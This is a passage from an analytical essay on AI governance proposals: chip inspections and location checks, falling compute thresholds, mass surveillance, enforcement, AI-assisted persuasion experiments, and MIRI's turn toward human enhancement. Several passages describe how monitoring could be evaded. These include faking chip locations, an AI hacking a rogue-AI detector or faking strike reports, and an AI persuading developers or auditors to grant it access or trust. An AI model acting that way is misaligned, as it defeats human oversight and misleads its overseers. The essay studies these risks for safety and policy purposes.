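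Suppose that a forbidden run uses n of the world's N chips for a year. A random inspection hits one of those chips with probability n/N, and in Shavit's example there is a 95 percent chance that the chip has saved some evidence. When n is a small share of N, his formula for a 90 percent chance of catching the run simplifies to

inspections per year = 2.4 × N / n

He considers a run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as the leading chip of 2023. The run would occupy about 106 chips for a year, so the world would need about 230,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, about 230 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

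If six developers cheated independently, a 90 percent chance of catching each would give only a 53 percent chance of catching them all (0.9⁶). Doubling the number of inspections would raise this to 94 percent. A more serious problem is that Shavit's basic calculation allows inspectors to find a run up to 30 days after it ends, when a dangerous AGI might already be operating. He suggests setting the threshold well below the forbidden size, so that inspectors catch a run before it is complete. This requires more inspections, because smaller runs use fewer chips.

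Shavit's scheme needs almost no AI, so governments would not have to wait for AI to be developed for it. But they have not agreed to let inspectors in, and they lack some of the technology. Shavit presents the scheme as a high-level design and lists several unsolved problems, such as telling AI training apart from climate modelling on the same chips.

Newer work has concentrated on tracking chips. Proposals from 2025 borrow from the control of nuclear and chemical materials. They would have states monitor shipments, keep inventories and build location checks into the chips. In 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on advanced chips sold abroad. By the end of that year Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built optional software to check where its chips are.

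Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a trusted server within a thousandth of a second over optical fibre, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Its owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the answer, but he cannot make the answer arrive early. He could still cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and putting a copy near the server.

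These checks would make smuggling harder, but they show only where a chip is, not what it is computing. They also do little about chips that companies have already sold. In 2023, Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of these, including many without the necessary security features and some that governments may not be able to find. Inspecting training runs does not help once a dangerous model exists, because people can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

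### How better algorithms lower the threshold

Inspectors can find a large training run because it uses so many chips, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a system that needs computing power C today will need, after t years,

C / gᵗ

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo cited an OpenAI measurement that algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. That measurement was for image recognition, and estimates for language models are usually higher. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, which people often round to threefold.

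The table applies these rates to one of Shavit's projections, a training run that would use 412,000 of 2023's leading chips for a year.

| Rate of improvement | Factor per year | Factor after seven years | Chips then needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44-fold in seven years | 1.7 | 44 | 9,400 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 | 1,450 | 280 |
| Threefold a year | 3 | 2,200 | 190 |

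A company with 9,400 chips is still easy to find, but 190 would fit in an ordinary office building. Epoch's range of plausible halving times ran from 5 to 14 months, so over seven years the compute needed could fall by a factor of between 64 and more than 100,000. Chips also get faster, which further reduces the number needed.

The same arithmetic shows how long monitoring can last. If the dangerous system needs R times as many chips as an evader could hide, monitoring fails after

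t = ln R / ln g

years. Someone who could hide 1,000 chips would be able to train the system in the table after about 11 years at the slower rate, or five and a half years at threefold a year. With 100,000 hidden chips, it would take between one and three years. Most of these periods are longer than the three months to two years for which, in Yudkowsky's best case, only a few developers would have AGI. But they are much shorter than the 20 years or more that an enhanced child would need to grow up and start research. Twenty years of threefold improvement would reduce the requirement by a factor of 3.5 billion.

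Progress will probably not continue at that rate for that long, and monitoring might slow it, since researchers often test new algorithms in large experiments. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AGI would need. Shavit hopes that the most worrying training runs will always be the largest of their time, which inspectors can catch with few samples. That would hold for many ordinary harms, because society can adapt to them while the technology is still expensive, but an AGI that could kill everyone would be just as dangerous after it became cheap.

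Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that the great powers could keep control of AGI for seven years while its hardware requirements fell 44-fold, if governments controlled all the training chips and AGI resembled nuclear weapons. By this he meant that nobody would be tempted to run it at greater power and everyone would know exactly where the danger began. He does not think AGI will be like that, because its owners would make more money by making it more powerful, until it passed some unknown threshold and destroyed the world.

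He also worried about another change as large as the rise of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), which he dates to about 2006. After such a change, the great powers might have to control individual GPUs. He would not be surprised if, after a hundred or a thousand years of research, an AGI could run on a home computer from 1995. Ngo doubted there would be another such change, because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly steadily for decades.

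Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years, and so argues for reaching an agreement soon. Governments could also try to stop research into better algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty would. But a new algorithm can begin as a few pages of notes, so governments would have to watch researchers as well as chips.

### Watching everyone

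If a dangerous AGI ever needs only a few home computers, surveillance will have to reach into people's homes. Shavit rejects this as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" and leaves personal computers out of his scheme. Bostrom (2019) describes what such surveillance might look like in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper about technologies that would devastate civilisation unless the world were much better governed.

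In Nick Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a deliberately Orwellian-named "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby, and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough built-in sensors. Encryption would not protect a secret AI project, because the cameras would record what its programmers typed.

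Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of its cost in 2019. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which is less than 1 percent of GDP only after adjusting for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, it is about 1.2 percent. Bostrom thinks lower spending on police, courts and prisons could plausibly more than cover the cost.

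As safeguards, the system's software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names unless an investigation requires them, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and letting each official see only what he needs. In a milder version, only people on a list of special concern would wear tags. A government afraid of AGI might start with AI researchers, a far smaller group than the general population.

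Bostrom argues that it may be necessary to build such a surveillance system before anyone needs it, because building it would take many years and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. The government could leave most of it switched off until it was needed. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on, but replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He does not conclude that the world should build it, and says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he thinks people already know them well.

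*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection matters less for AGI than for home-made bombs, because the developers Yudkowsky fears do not want to kill anyone. They think their AI is safe or that somebody else will build one anyway.

Bostrom's own classification gives a stronger reason to doubt that the panopticon would help. He distinguishes dangers posed by individuals from those posed by states and other powerful groups with an incentive to do something destructive. Surveillance works against individuals but does much less against a state that wants the dangerous technology, because that state controls the police. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as an example of the second kind of danger, and says that solving this problem reliably requires effective global governance. He even thinks that better domestic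 surveillance might make conflicts between states worse.

### Who would enforce the rules

Most surveillance proposals leave out enforcement, but Critch's "AI immune system" includes electromagnetic-pulse emitters to disable machines running rogue AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asked how anyone would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, to spare civilians, and if so, who would control the drones and whether this "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. Any worldwide system would have to settle these questions, however many companies and countries had built it. Critch answers that a process shared among companies and countries would frighten people less than one laboratory acting alone. That may be true, but a country that refused to join would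 still have to be persuaded, left alone or forced.

Other readers of Critch's post discussed whether the machinery would work. One, who knew hardware security well, argued that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack. These run fixed code, accept very few inputs and have several computers that check one another. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI could hardly be so simple, because it would have to analyse complicated data from unsafe machines and its owners would need to keep updating it. A clever AI might hack the detector to suppress its alerts, shield some computers from the pulses, or fake the signals that report a successful strike.

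The hardware specialist also thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons rely on explosives, so the network would amount to a fleet of missiles. A false alarm would then launch a missile, and if the network were in the United States and the suspected AI in China or Russia, the target would be in a nuclear power. This objection applies less to a system that only cuts off electricity or sends inspectors, but those methods require the cooperation of whoever controls the building.

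### Too weak without force, too dangerous with it

Yudkowsky's premises imply that surveillance without enforcement is too weak, and that adding enforcement makes it dangerous. Surveillance alone is indeed too weak to stop a developer or a state determined to go ahead. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The world knew what was happening and did not stop it. Many people consider it a success for arms control that only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but on Yudkowsky's assumptions a single unsafe AGI would be enough to kill everyone.

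Surveillance is more useful when states would like to hold back but do not trust one another. Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random because it wanted to know that the United States was keeping to the same limits. In the 2021 conversation, Carl Shulman said that treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons had verification provisions that worked, while the treaty on biological weapons had none because the great powers did not care much about such weapons. He imagined an AI version of that treaty, in which governments sign a pleasant statement of principles and then build AGI anyway, which Yudkowsky found "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE". Inspections could therefore make a real difference to an agreement, even though inspectors could not enforce it.

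The danger of abuse depends mostly on who is under surveillance. Chip inspectors would visit a few hundred companies and government sites. They might steal commercial secrets or favour one country's developers, but they would learn little about ordinary people. A system that watches everyone could protect a tyrant for as long as it worked. The East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 people, and depended on their loyalty. A system that used AI to analyse recordings would need far fewer employees, so fewer people could refuse to take part. Bostrom fears that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

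These two kinds of surveillance are harder to keep separate than they seem. As thresholds fell, a government would be under pressure to extend inspections from data centres to offices and homes, and each extension would seem small. A treaty could limit inspectors to large groups of chips and expire after a fixed number of years. That would reduce the risk of tyranny, but it would also let a small hidden project escape detection.

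With or without force, the plan's main obstacle is getting governments to agree on what to forbid and be willing to act when somebody breaks the rules. Narrow AI does not remove that obstacle. It would help analysts and inspectors find large AI projects faster and more cheaply, but they could find most of them today without it. Arbital lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring as a borderline pivotal act, and there too the difficulty is mostly in creating the government.

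## AI-assisted persuasion of the public and of governments

Inspections and treaties depend on governments wanting them, so the remaining proposal is to use AI to persuade the public and governments. This needs no new science, because AI systems can already argue fluently, and researchers have measured the effects on tens of thousands of people.

AI-assisted persuasion covers tools that differ greatly in power. A public chatbot would give ordinary people accurate arguments about the danger of AI. An assistant for people who lobby officials would research the law, anticipate objections and draft briefings. A superhuman persuader would talk to presidents and party leaders, or write what others say to them, and would persuade them even when the best diplomats could not.

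### Too weak at one end, too dangerous at the other

In point 7 of MIRI's text of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter as a public chatbot "will be cool" but won't stop a rival from destroying the world. He doesn't explain why its arguments would fail. A plausible reason is that good arguments improve what people believe on average, while the danger comes from the least careful developer, who may be the last person to change their mind.

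Point 3 applies to the superhuman persuader. It lists kinds of AI that developers must get right on the first attempt, including one that can build nanotechnology and one "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" that has any two-way channel to people, authorised or not. In Yudkowsky's story of how an AI might kill everyone, the AI needs both abilities, because it has to bribe or persuade somebody to mix the proteins it has ordered. Point 10 adds that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape their control just by producing outputs for them to look at.

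An AI that can talk a hostile government into giving up a profitable technology can presumably also talk its own developers into giving it an internet connection. The developers may be easier to persuade, because they deal with it every day and want it to succeed.

Yudkowsky doesn't discuss an AI assistant for advocates. It could be fairly safe, since people would check its drafts and do the talking themselves. But a good lobbying firm can already do the research and drafting, so the assistant would mostly save money.

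GPT-4 on Twitter is far less capable than an AI that manipulates heads of state. An AI between the two might be persuasive enough to matter but too weak to take control of anyone. Yudkowsky's general argument makes this doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

### The case for an AI that knows little about people

An AI has to understand people to persuade them, but some alignment researchers want the first powerful AI systems to understand people as little as possible. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AGI that designs a transit system for a new city and submits its plans to human inspectors. If the AGI has no model of people, a plan that impresses the inspectors is probably good, because the AGI couldn't have aimed for their approval. If it does model people, it may have found a plan that suits the inspectors' tastes better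 than the city's needs, and the inspectors can't easily tell because they have only their own judgement to test it with.

This problem is worst for an AI built to persuade, because its whole task is to win people's approval. Its developers could count how many people it convinced, but the count would not show whether those people should have been convinced, or whether the AI had convinced the developers too.

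Kumar and Garrabrant admit that human models are hard to avoid. A transit system is for people, so even describing the task gives the AI some information about them. Arbital's entry on the "behaviorist genie" proposes a partial restriction. Arbital uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. A behaviorist genie can't model minds in more detail than some approved class of simple models allows. It would have more trouble deceiving or blackmailing its programmers, and would not simulate people so closely that the simulations might suffer. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might still understand matter and machines well enough to do something pivotal, but he called the restriction very severe because it would rule out several obvious ways of teaching the AI what people want.

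Of the four modest proposals, persuasion most directly requires knowledge of human minds, which these researchers would like to keep from an AI. A behaviorist genie, an AI designed not to model minds in detail, might build a brain scanner but could hardly negotiate a treaty. Today's language models already know about human minds because they learned to write from enormous amounts of human conversation.

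### Experiments with conspiracy theories and debates

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that talking with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and that the effect was still present two months later. The 2,190 believers in the study discussed the evidence with the model, which tailored its arguments to each person. The effect occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the conversations also weakened belief in conspiracies they had not mentioned. Influential psychological theories had suggested that such beliefs would be hard to change, because they held that believers need them and resist evidence against them.

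This is the best evidence in favour of the public chatbot. A model of the same generation as the one in Yudkowsky's example used evidence to change the minds of people whom many psychologists had thought impossible to persuade. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), has since found that chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs about health even though people perceive them as AI. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which Costello also led, shows that the same method can also strengthen conspiracy beliefs.

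*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI on questions of opinion rather than on conspiracy theories, where one side has the facts. In the experiment, 900 people debated propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant spent about ten minutes arguing in writing against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

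When GPT-4 had this personal data, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in ordinary debates between people. Without it, GPT-4 did not clearly beat human opponents. However, the advantage may not have come from tailoring arguments to each person. *Author Correction* (Salvi et al., 2026) corrects a calculation error in the comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data, and the difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07 instead of 0.04). The advantage over people was also not significant on the topics where opinions were strongest. Participants gave their final opinions right after the debate, so the experiment can't show how long any change lasted.

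### Political opinions on a larger scale

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes much larger experiments, run for the British government's AI Security Institute and several universities. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

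A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Storytelling, appeals to moral values and other techniques from the psychology of persuasion worked less well than facts. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

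Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which neither tailored messages nor long conversations were more persuasive than a single basic argument.

Comparisons with election campaigns have also had mixed results, though newer models seem to do better. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed Americans' views more than a 30- to 60-second campaign video did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with four models from August 2025 and found them more persuasive than the videos.

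Votes for a familiar candidate are harder to move than opinions about a policy. In an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot moved people's preferences towards its candidate by a couple of points out of 100, Scientific American reports. About one voter in 25 in the United States switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, according to The Spokesman-Review, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland.

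### AI against expert persuaders

Until 2026, it was unclear whether AI could out-persuade skilled and well-paid people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared six leading models with several groups of people, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. One group was made up of debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves. Another was made up of canvassers from a British fundraising firm, half of whom had held more than about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In the main experiments, a typical text conversation about a British policy lasted 14 minutes.

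| Persuader | Preparation | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
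| AI limited to human speed and message length | None | About 10 |
| AI without these limits | None | About 13 |

The researchers estimated the effect of each of 275 people separately, and none was more persuasive than the AI. A coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, study how it had been prompted and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After using it, they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

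This result is discouraging for the idea of giving advocates an AI assistant. If eight hours of lessons from a better persuader hardly help a champion debater, they probably won't make a lobbyist much more persuasive. But the experiment put assistants at one disadvantage, because nobody could paste in prepared text. An advocate who takes an AI's briefing into a minister's office has the AI's material at hand and may also have the minister's trust, whereas the persuaders in the experiment were strangers.

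The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limited AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted very well how persuasive each kind of persuader was, human or AI.

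*Artificial Influence* (2023) had predicted other advantages for AI. An AI never gets tired, has no reputation to lose, and can write many drafts and send the most persuasive one. These advantages may matter in a long campaign, but in a 14-minute conversation the main one seems to have been that the AI could say much more. Nothing in these results suggests that the AI understood people better than the debaters did.

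### How accurate the arguments are

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive methods often produced the least accurate claims. The researchers had a language model check more than 466,000 of the AI systems' claims, and human fact-checkers checked a sample. About 81 percent of the claims were accurate. When the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue with information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The combination of settings that they estimated would be the most persuasive, with an effect of almost 16 points, had an error rate of about 30 percent.

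The errors do not seem to make the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more convincing. An AI that has to produce many claims seems to run out of good ones. An honest campaign could therefore check every claim before using it. It would lose some of the AI's speed but might lose little persuasive power.

Audiences would not reward a persuasion campaign for checking its facts. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of false claims in a conversation and participants' sense that the other side had made things up. People felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A campaign that checks its facts can also deceive people, because accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as a researcher told AIhub.

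### From an opinion to an action

A government that wants to restrict AI needs supporters who will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The study had 14,779 participants. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

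The AI changed opinions most when it argued with information, but this approach gathered the fewest signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. An AI like this could therefore help mobilise people who already fear AGI, but persuading the unconvinced seems to be a different task from getting them to act.

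The tests with canvassers also included one real action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered another bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either.

Opinions had mostly drifted back by September 2026, when the researchers asked participants in the policy experiments for their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An effect of about two points after ten months is impressive for a fifteen-minute conversation, but it would add little to public support for a treaty.

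People also have to be willing to talk. All these participants were paid volunteers. If one adult in twenty had such a conversation and responded as they did, the national average would rise by about 0.6 points immediately (0.05 × 12.9) and be about 0.1 points above its starting level ten months later. A campaign could repeat the conversations, and the effects might add up, but nobody has tested this. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* likewise reports that the difficulty of getting many people to engage with political chatbots substantially limits their effect.

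### Writing to legislators

Very little research has tested AI persuasion on people in government. In 2020, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and a colleague sent about 35,000 emails to American state legislators. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* explains that students wrote some of the emails, on six issues such as gun control and taxes, and that GPT-3 wrote others after being trained on the students' letters. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, the more than 7,100 legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human letters and 15.4 percent of the AI letters.

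The experiment shows that a primitive language model could get replies from legislators' offices. Such replies often come from staff, and they aren't evidence that any legislator changed his mind or his vote. If letters written by language models became common, legislators would have good reason to stop treating their mail as a sign of what voters want, which would hurt honest advocates too.

### From public opinion to a treaty that lasts

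Even after a large and permanent change in public opinion, several more steps would be needed to reach an agreement between rival powers. In 1999, the United States Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although polls had found large majorities of Americans in favour. Most voters did not care about the treaty enough to punish a senator who voted against it. An AI-assisted campaign would have to make voters care more about AGI than about prices or immigration, and keep them caring for years.

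The other side's public is harder to reach. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China, and the Chinese government censors the domestic ones. A persuader would have to convince a small group of well-advised officials who would know that a foreign rival wanted them to give something up. They could spend weeks checking its claims, while the study participants had only minutes. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an AI loses some of its influence over people who think it is politically biased, at least in conversations about economic misconceptions. Officials would have much stronger grounds for suspicion if the AI belonged to another state.

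An agreement on AGI must also outlast the people who sign it. Each government would have to give up profits and military advantages every year, and keep believing that its rivals were doing the same. Persuasion can help to start such an agreement, but maintaining it depends in large part on inspections and penalties. An election campaign needs only about half the votes, but a campaign for an AGI agreement has to convince every country able to build AGI.

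### The gain-of-function challenge

In the discussion under Critch's post, Yudkowsky proposed a test for anyone who hoped the world would agree on strong measures against AGI. He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first. In this research, biologists make viruses more dangerous, for example by helping them spread between mammals, to learn how a pandemic might begin. He thought a ban would be far easier to achieve than a worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI.

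American officials had worried about such research for years. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how they summoned the virologist Michael Imperiale in 2012 to read two papers about altering a lethal bird flu so that it might spread among people. A foreign government considered one of the drafts too dangerous to post or email. The United States stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017.

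In early 2025, The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reported that President Trump was about to ban the research by executive order. The order he signed that May cut off or paused federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work, but it did not by itself outlaw privately funded work and could not bind other countries. So after thirteen years of argument and a pandemic that many Americans blame on a laboratory, the result was a partial restriction in one country.

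Another participant thought that AGI would be even harder to regulate than gain-of-function research, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody makes a fortune from gain-of-function research. There had also already been proposals for regulation and frightening demonstrations. A commenter replied that governments might act faster if shown an AI that could overthrow one, because states protect themselves more eagerly than they protect their citizens. This is plausible, but COVID-19 severely damaged the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and neither responded with a general ban on gain-of-function research.

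The challenge is good evidence that sound arguments and frightening facts are not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI persuasion, since no AI took part in the campaign against gain-of-function research. A believer in AI persuasion could treat the challenge as an experiment. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* suggests campaigning for a ban partly to learn how to get dangerous AI banned. A failed campaign would do less harm than a clumsy attempt to regulate AI, which might turn the industry or one political party against AI regulation. Nobody appears to have tried this with an AI persuader.

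### Whose side the persuader would be on

A campaign to halt AI would face opponents with the same tools and more money. AI companies, for example, have an interest in arguing against a halt. Chatbots have persuaded people both for and against the same candidates, so if both sides use equally good persuaders, much of the advantage of using them may cancel out.

Opponents of a treaty may have better tools than its advocates. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the most persuasive models can decide which positions they will argue for. The companies that a treaty would restrain own the most persuasive models and could prevent them from arguing for it. Advocates might use a small model instead, because AI persuasion does not depend entirely on size. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least twelve replies from a small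 open model at each turn. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. But anyone else can do this too, including a government that wants its citizens to support an AI race.

Some people prefer persuasion to sabotage because it requires the other side's consent. That advantage depends on the persuader offering reasons that people can examine and reject. If an AI instead finds the words that will make a particular president sign a treaty whatever its merits, his signature is no more voluntary than if the AI had hacked his computer. The treaty probably would not last, because his successor and his generals would not have had the same conversation, and a government that discovered the manipulation would reasonably treat it as an attack.

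The line between argument and manipulation is not always clear, but a reasonable test is whether a method would work about as well for a false conclusion as for a true one. By that test, giving someone 37 claims in 15 minutes is suspect even when every claim is true, because people in the experiments could not tell true claims from false ones. Developers would show users more respect by building a chatbot that makes claims more slowly, shows its sources and gives the best opposing arguments, though it would probably change fewer minds.

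One defender of pivotal acts has imagined an AI that persuades the world to turn away from catastrophe, using superhumanly good arguments and no deception. This avoids the problem of consent, but only because the AI is already fully aligned. A developer who could build it would already have solved alignment, the problem that the persuasion was meant to give people more time to solve.

Honest persuasion may not need AI. A participant in the same debates told an eminent historian about the danger of AI, and the historian immediately asked whether we shouldn't ban it. Since 2023, MIRI has relied mainly on books, interviews and meetings with officials. An AI would make such work cheaper. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, so 50 million conversations would cost about £1.6 billion. An AI could hold them for a small fraction of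 that. But a determined government could afford the canvassers, and cost is not why governments have failed to agree.

### What the 2026 results change

The experiments of 2026 weaken one part of the case that AI persuasion is too weak. In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that a language model could argue better than a gifted person. AI systems now argue better than champions in text because of their speed and volume, which is the kind of advantage a weak pivotal act would need. But Yudkowsky's claim in the Twitter example was that better public arguments would not stop a rival laboratory, and an effect that shrinks from 13 points to 2 within a year gives little reason to think he was wrong. A small shift in opinion at the right moment could still matter a great deal in a country where the public is already close to forcing a decision.

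The results provide less evidence about point 3 than the headlines suggest. The AI systems tested did not make people do whatever the operator wanted. They moved the average opinion by about an eighth of the scale and persuaded people to give away some pence from a small bonus. Size alone did not make models dramatically more persuasive either. In the 2025 experiments, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add fewer than 5. Changes in training between two versions of GPT-4o, with no known difference in size, added 3.5 points in less than a year. The trend with size comes from models from 2025 and earlier, so we can't use it to predict what an AI much smarter than any person could do.

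A nearer danger is that people who audit AIs may judge what they read as poorly as the participants did. Developers decide whether to trust an AI partly by reading its explanations of what it did and why. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that an AI with the wrong goals could try to persuade its auditors. An auditor has more time than a survey participant and can check computer records as well as words. But these experiments suggest that an auditor who relies on whether an explanation sounds honest will often be wrong, and an AI could benefit from his mistakes without superhuman cunning.

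## Why MIRI's leaders now favour enhancement and uploading after a halt

MIRI's leaders reject all weak pivotal acts, yet they now recommend human intelligence enhancement and brain uploading, two technologies that were supposed to make such an act possible. In a footnote to its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability" and should leave it to enhanced or uploaded people. Others at MIRI have different levels of hope in alignment research by unenhanced people.

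Yudkowsky and Soares still hold their earlier view of weak AI. They reject the plan in which a developer uses an AI to produce smarter researchers, who then have to end the danger before a rival builds an AGI. They favour having governments stop the rivals first, so that biologists or neuroscientists can take as long as they need and the people they enhance or upload can work on alignment without a race. This plan can use a slow method and doesn't require an AI to do anything decisive. But durability matters even more, because the whole plan depends on the halt lasting long enough.

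MIRI changed its opinion of governments. Until 2023, it had much more hope that somebody would use an aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than that states would agree to a halt. Then its hope in technical alignment research fell, and the public took its warnings more seriously than it had expected. MIRI also thought AGI might be close. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median guess was that AGI was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years. A child conceived on the day of the poll would be only about eight years old at the median date, so genetic enhancement was of little use to MIRI without a halt.

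In 2008, Yudkowsky called improving the brain a harder engineering problem than building an AI. Favouring enhancement now is consistent with that view. If states can halt AI development for several decades, the harder problem may be the better one to work on, provided that failing at it doesn't kill everyone.

### What regulators can judge

Soares also argues in the strategy update that regulators may have difficulty telling when it is safe to end a halt. A halt has to end some day because MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually and would consider it an enormous tragedy if that never happened. Soares suggests that researchers stop trying to build an AGI from scratch and pursue emulation or enhancement instead, because the risks are far lower and the criteria for success much clearer. Enhanced or uploaded people might also provide many of the near-term benefits of an aligned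 AGI, such as a lower risk of human extinction.

The point about risk is stronger than the point about clear criteria. If a regulator wrongly approves a gene-editing treatment, some patients suffer, but doctors notice and stop using it. On MIRI's assumptions, nobody could correct the mistake of wrongly approving an AGI. The point about clear criteria is fair for enhancement, since a test can show whether a treated adult solves harder problems than before, but less convincing for uploading, because neuroscientists have no agreed standard for checking an emulation.

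Soares's proposal also mostly postpones the hardest judgement. Officials would still have to decide one day whether to believe enhanced researchers who said they could build a safe superintelligence, though they could take their time over it.

### From an interview to a book

Yudkowsky discussed the idea with interviewer Daniel Faggella in 2025, in The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. In the comments on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a reader objected that a researcher with an IQ of 200 could hardly control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another replied that the researcher would only have to design an AI whose goals matched humanity's, not control it.

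The second reader also had doubts about enhancement. If the trouble is that people are too optimistic about their own ideas, an organisation could adopt a central rule to act only when extremely certain. This would probably help with or without enhancement. But a cautious organisation that can't recognise a correct solution will never proceed, which is safe but gives the halt no natural end.

Later that year, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, they call enhancement the most promising of many possible paths that don't rely on AI, but they insist that AI development must halt first. Enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development." They argue that enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and could not win a race to build aligned superintelligence within six years.

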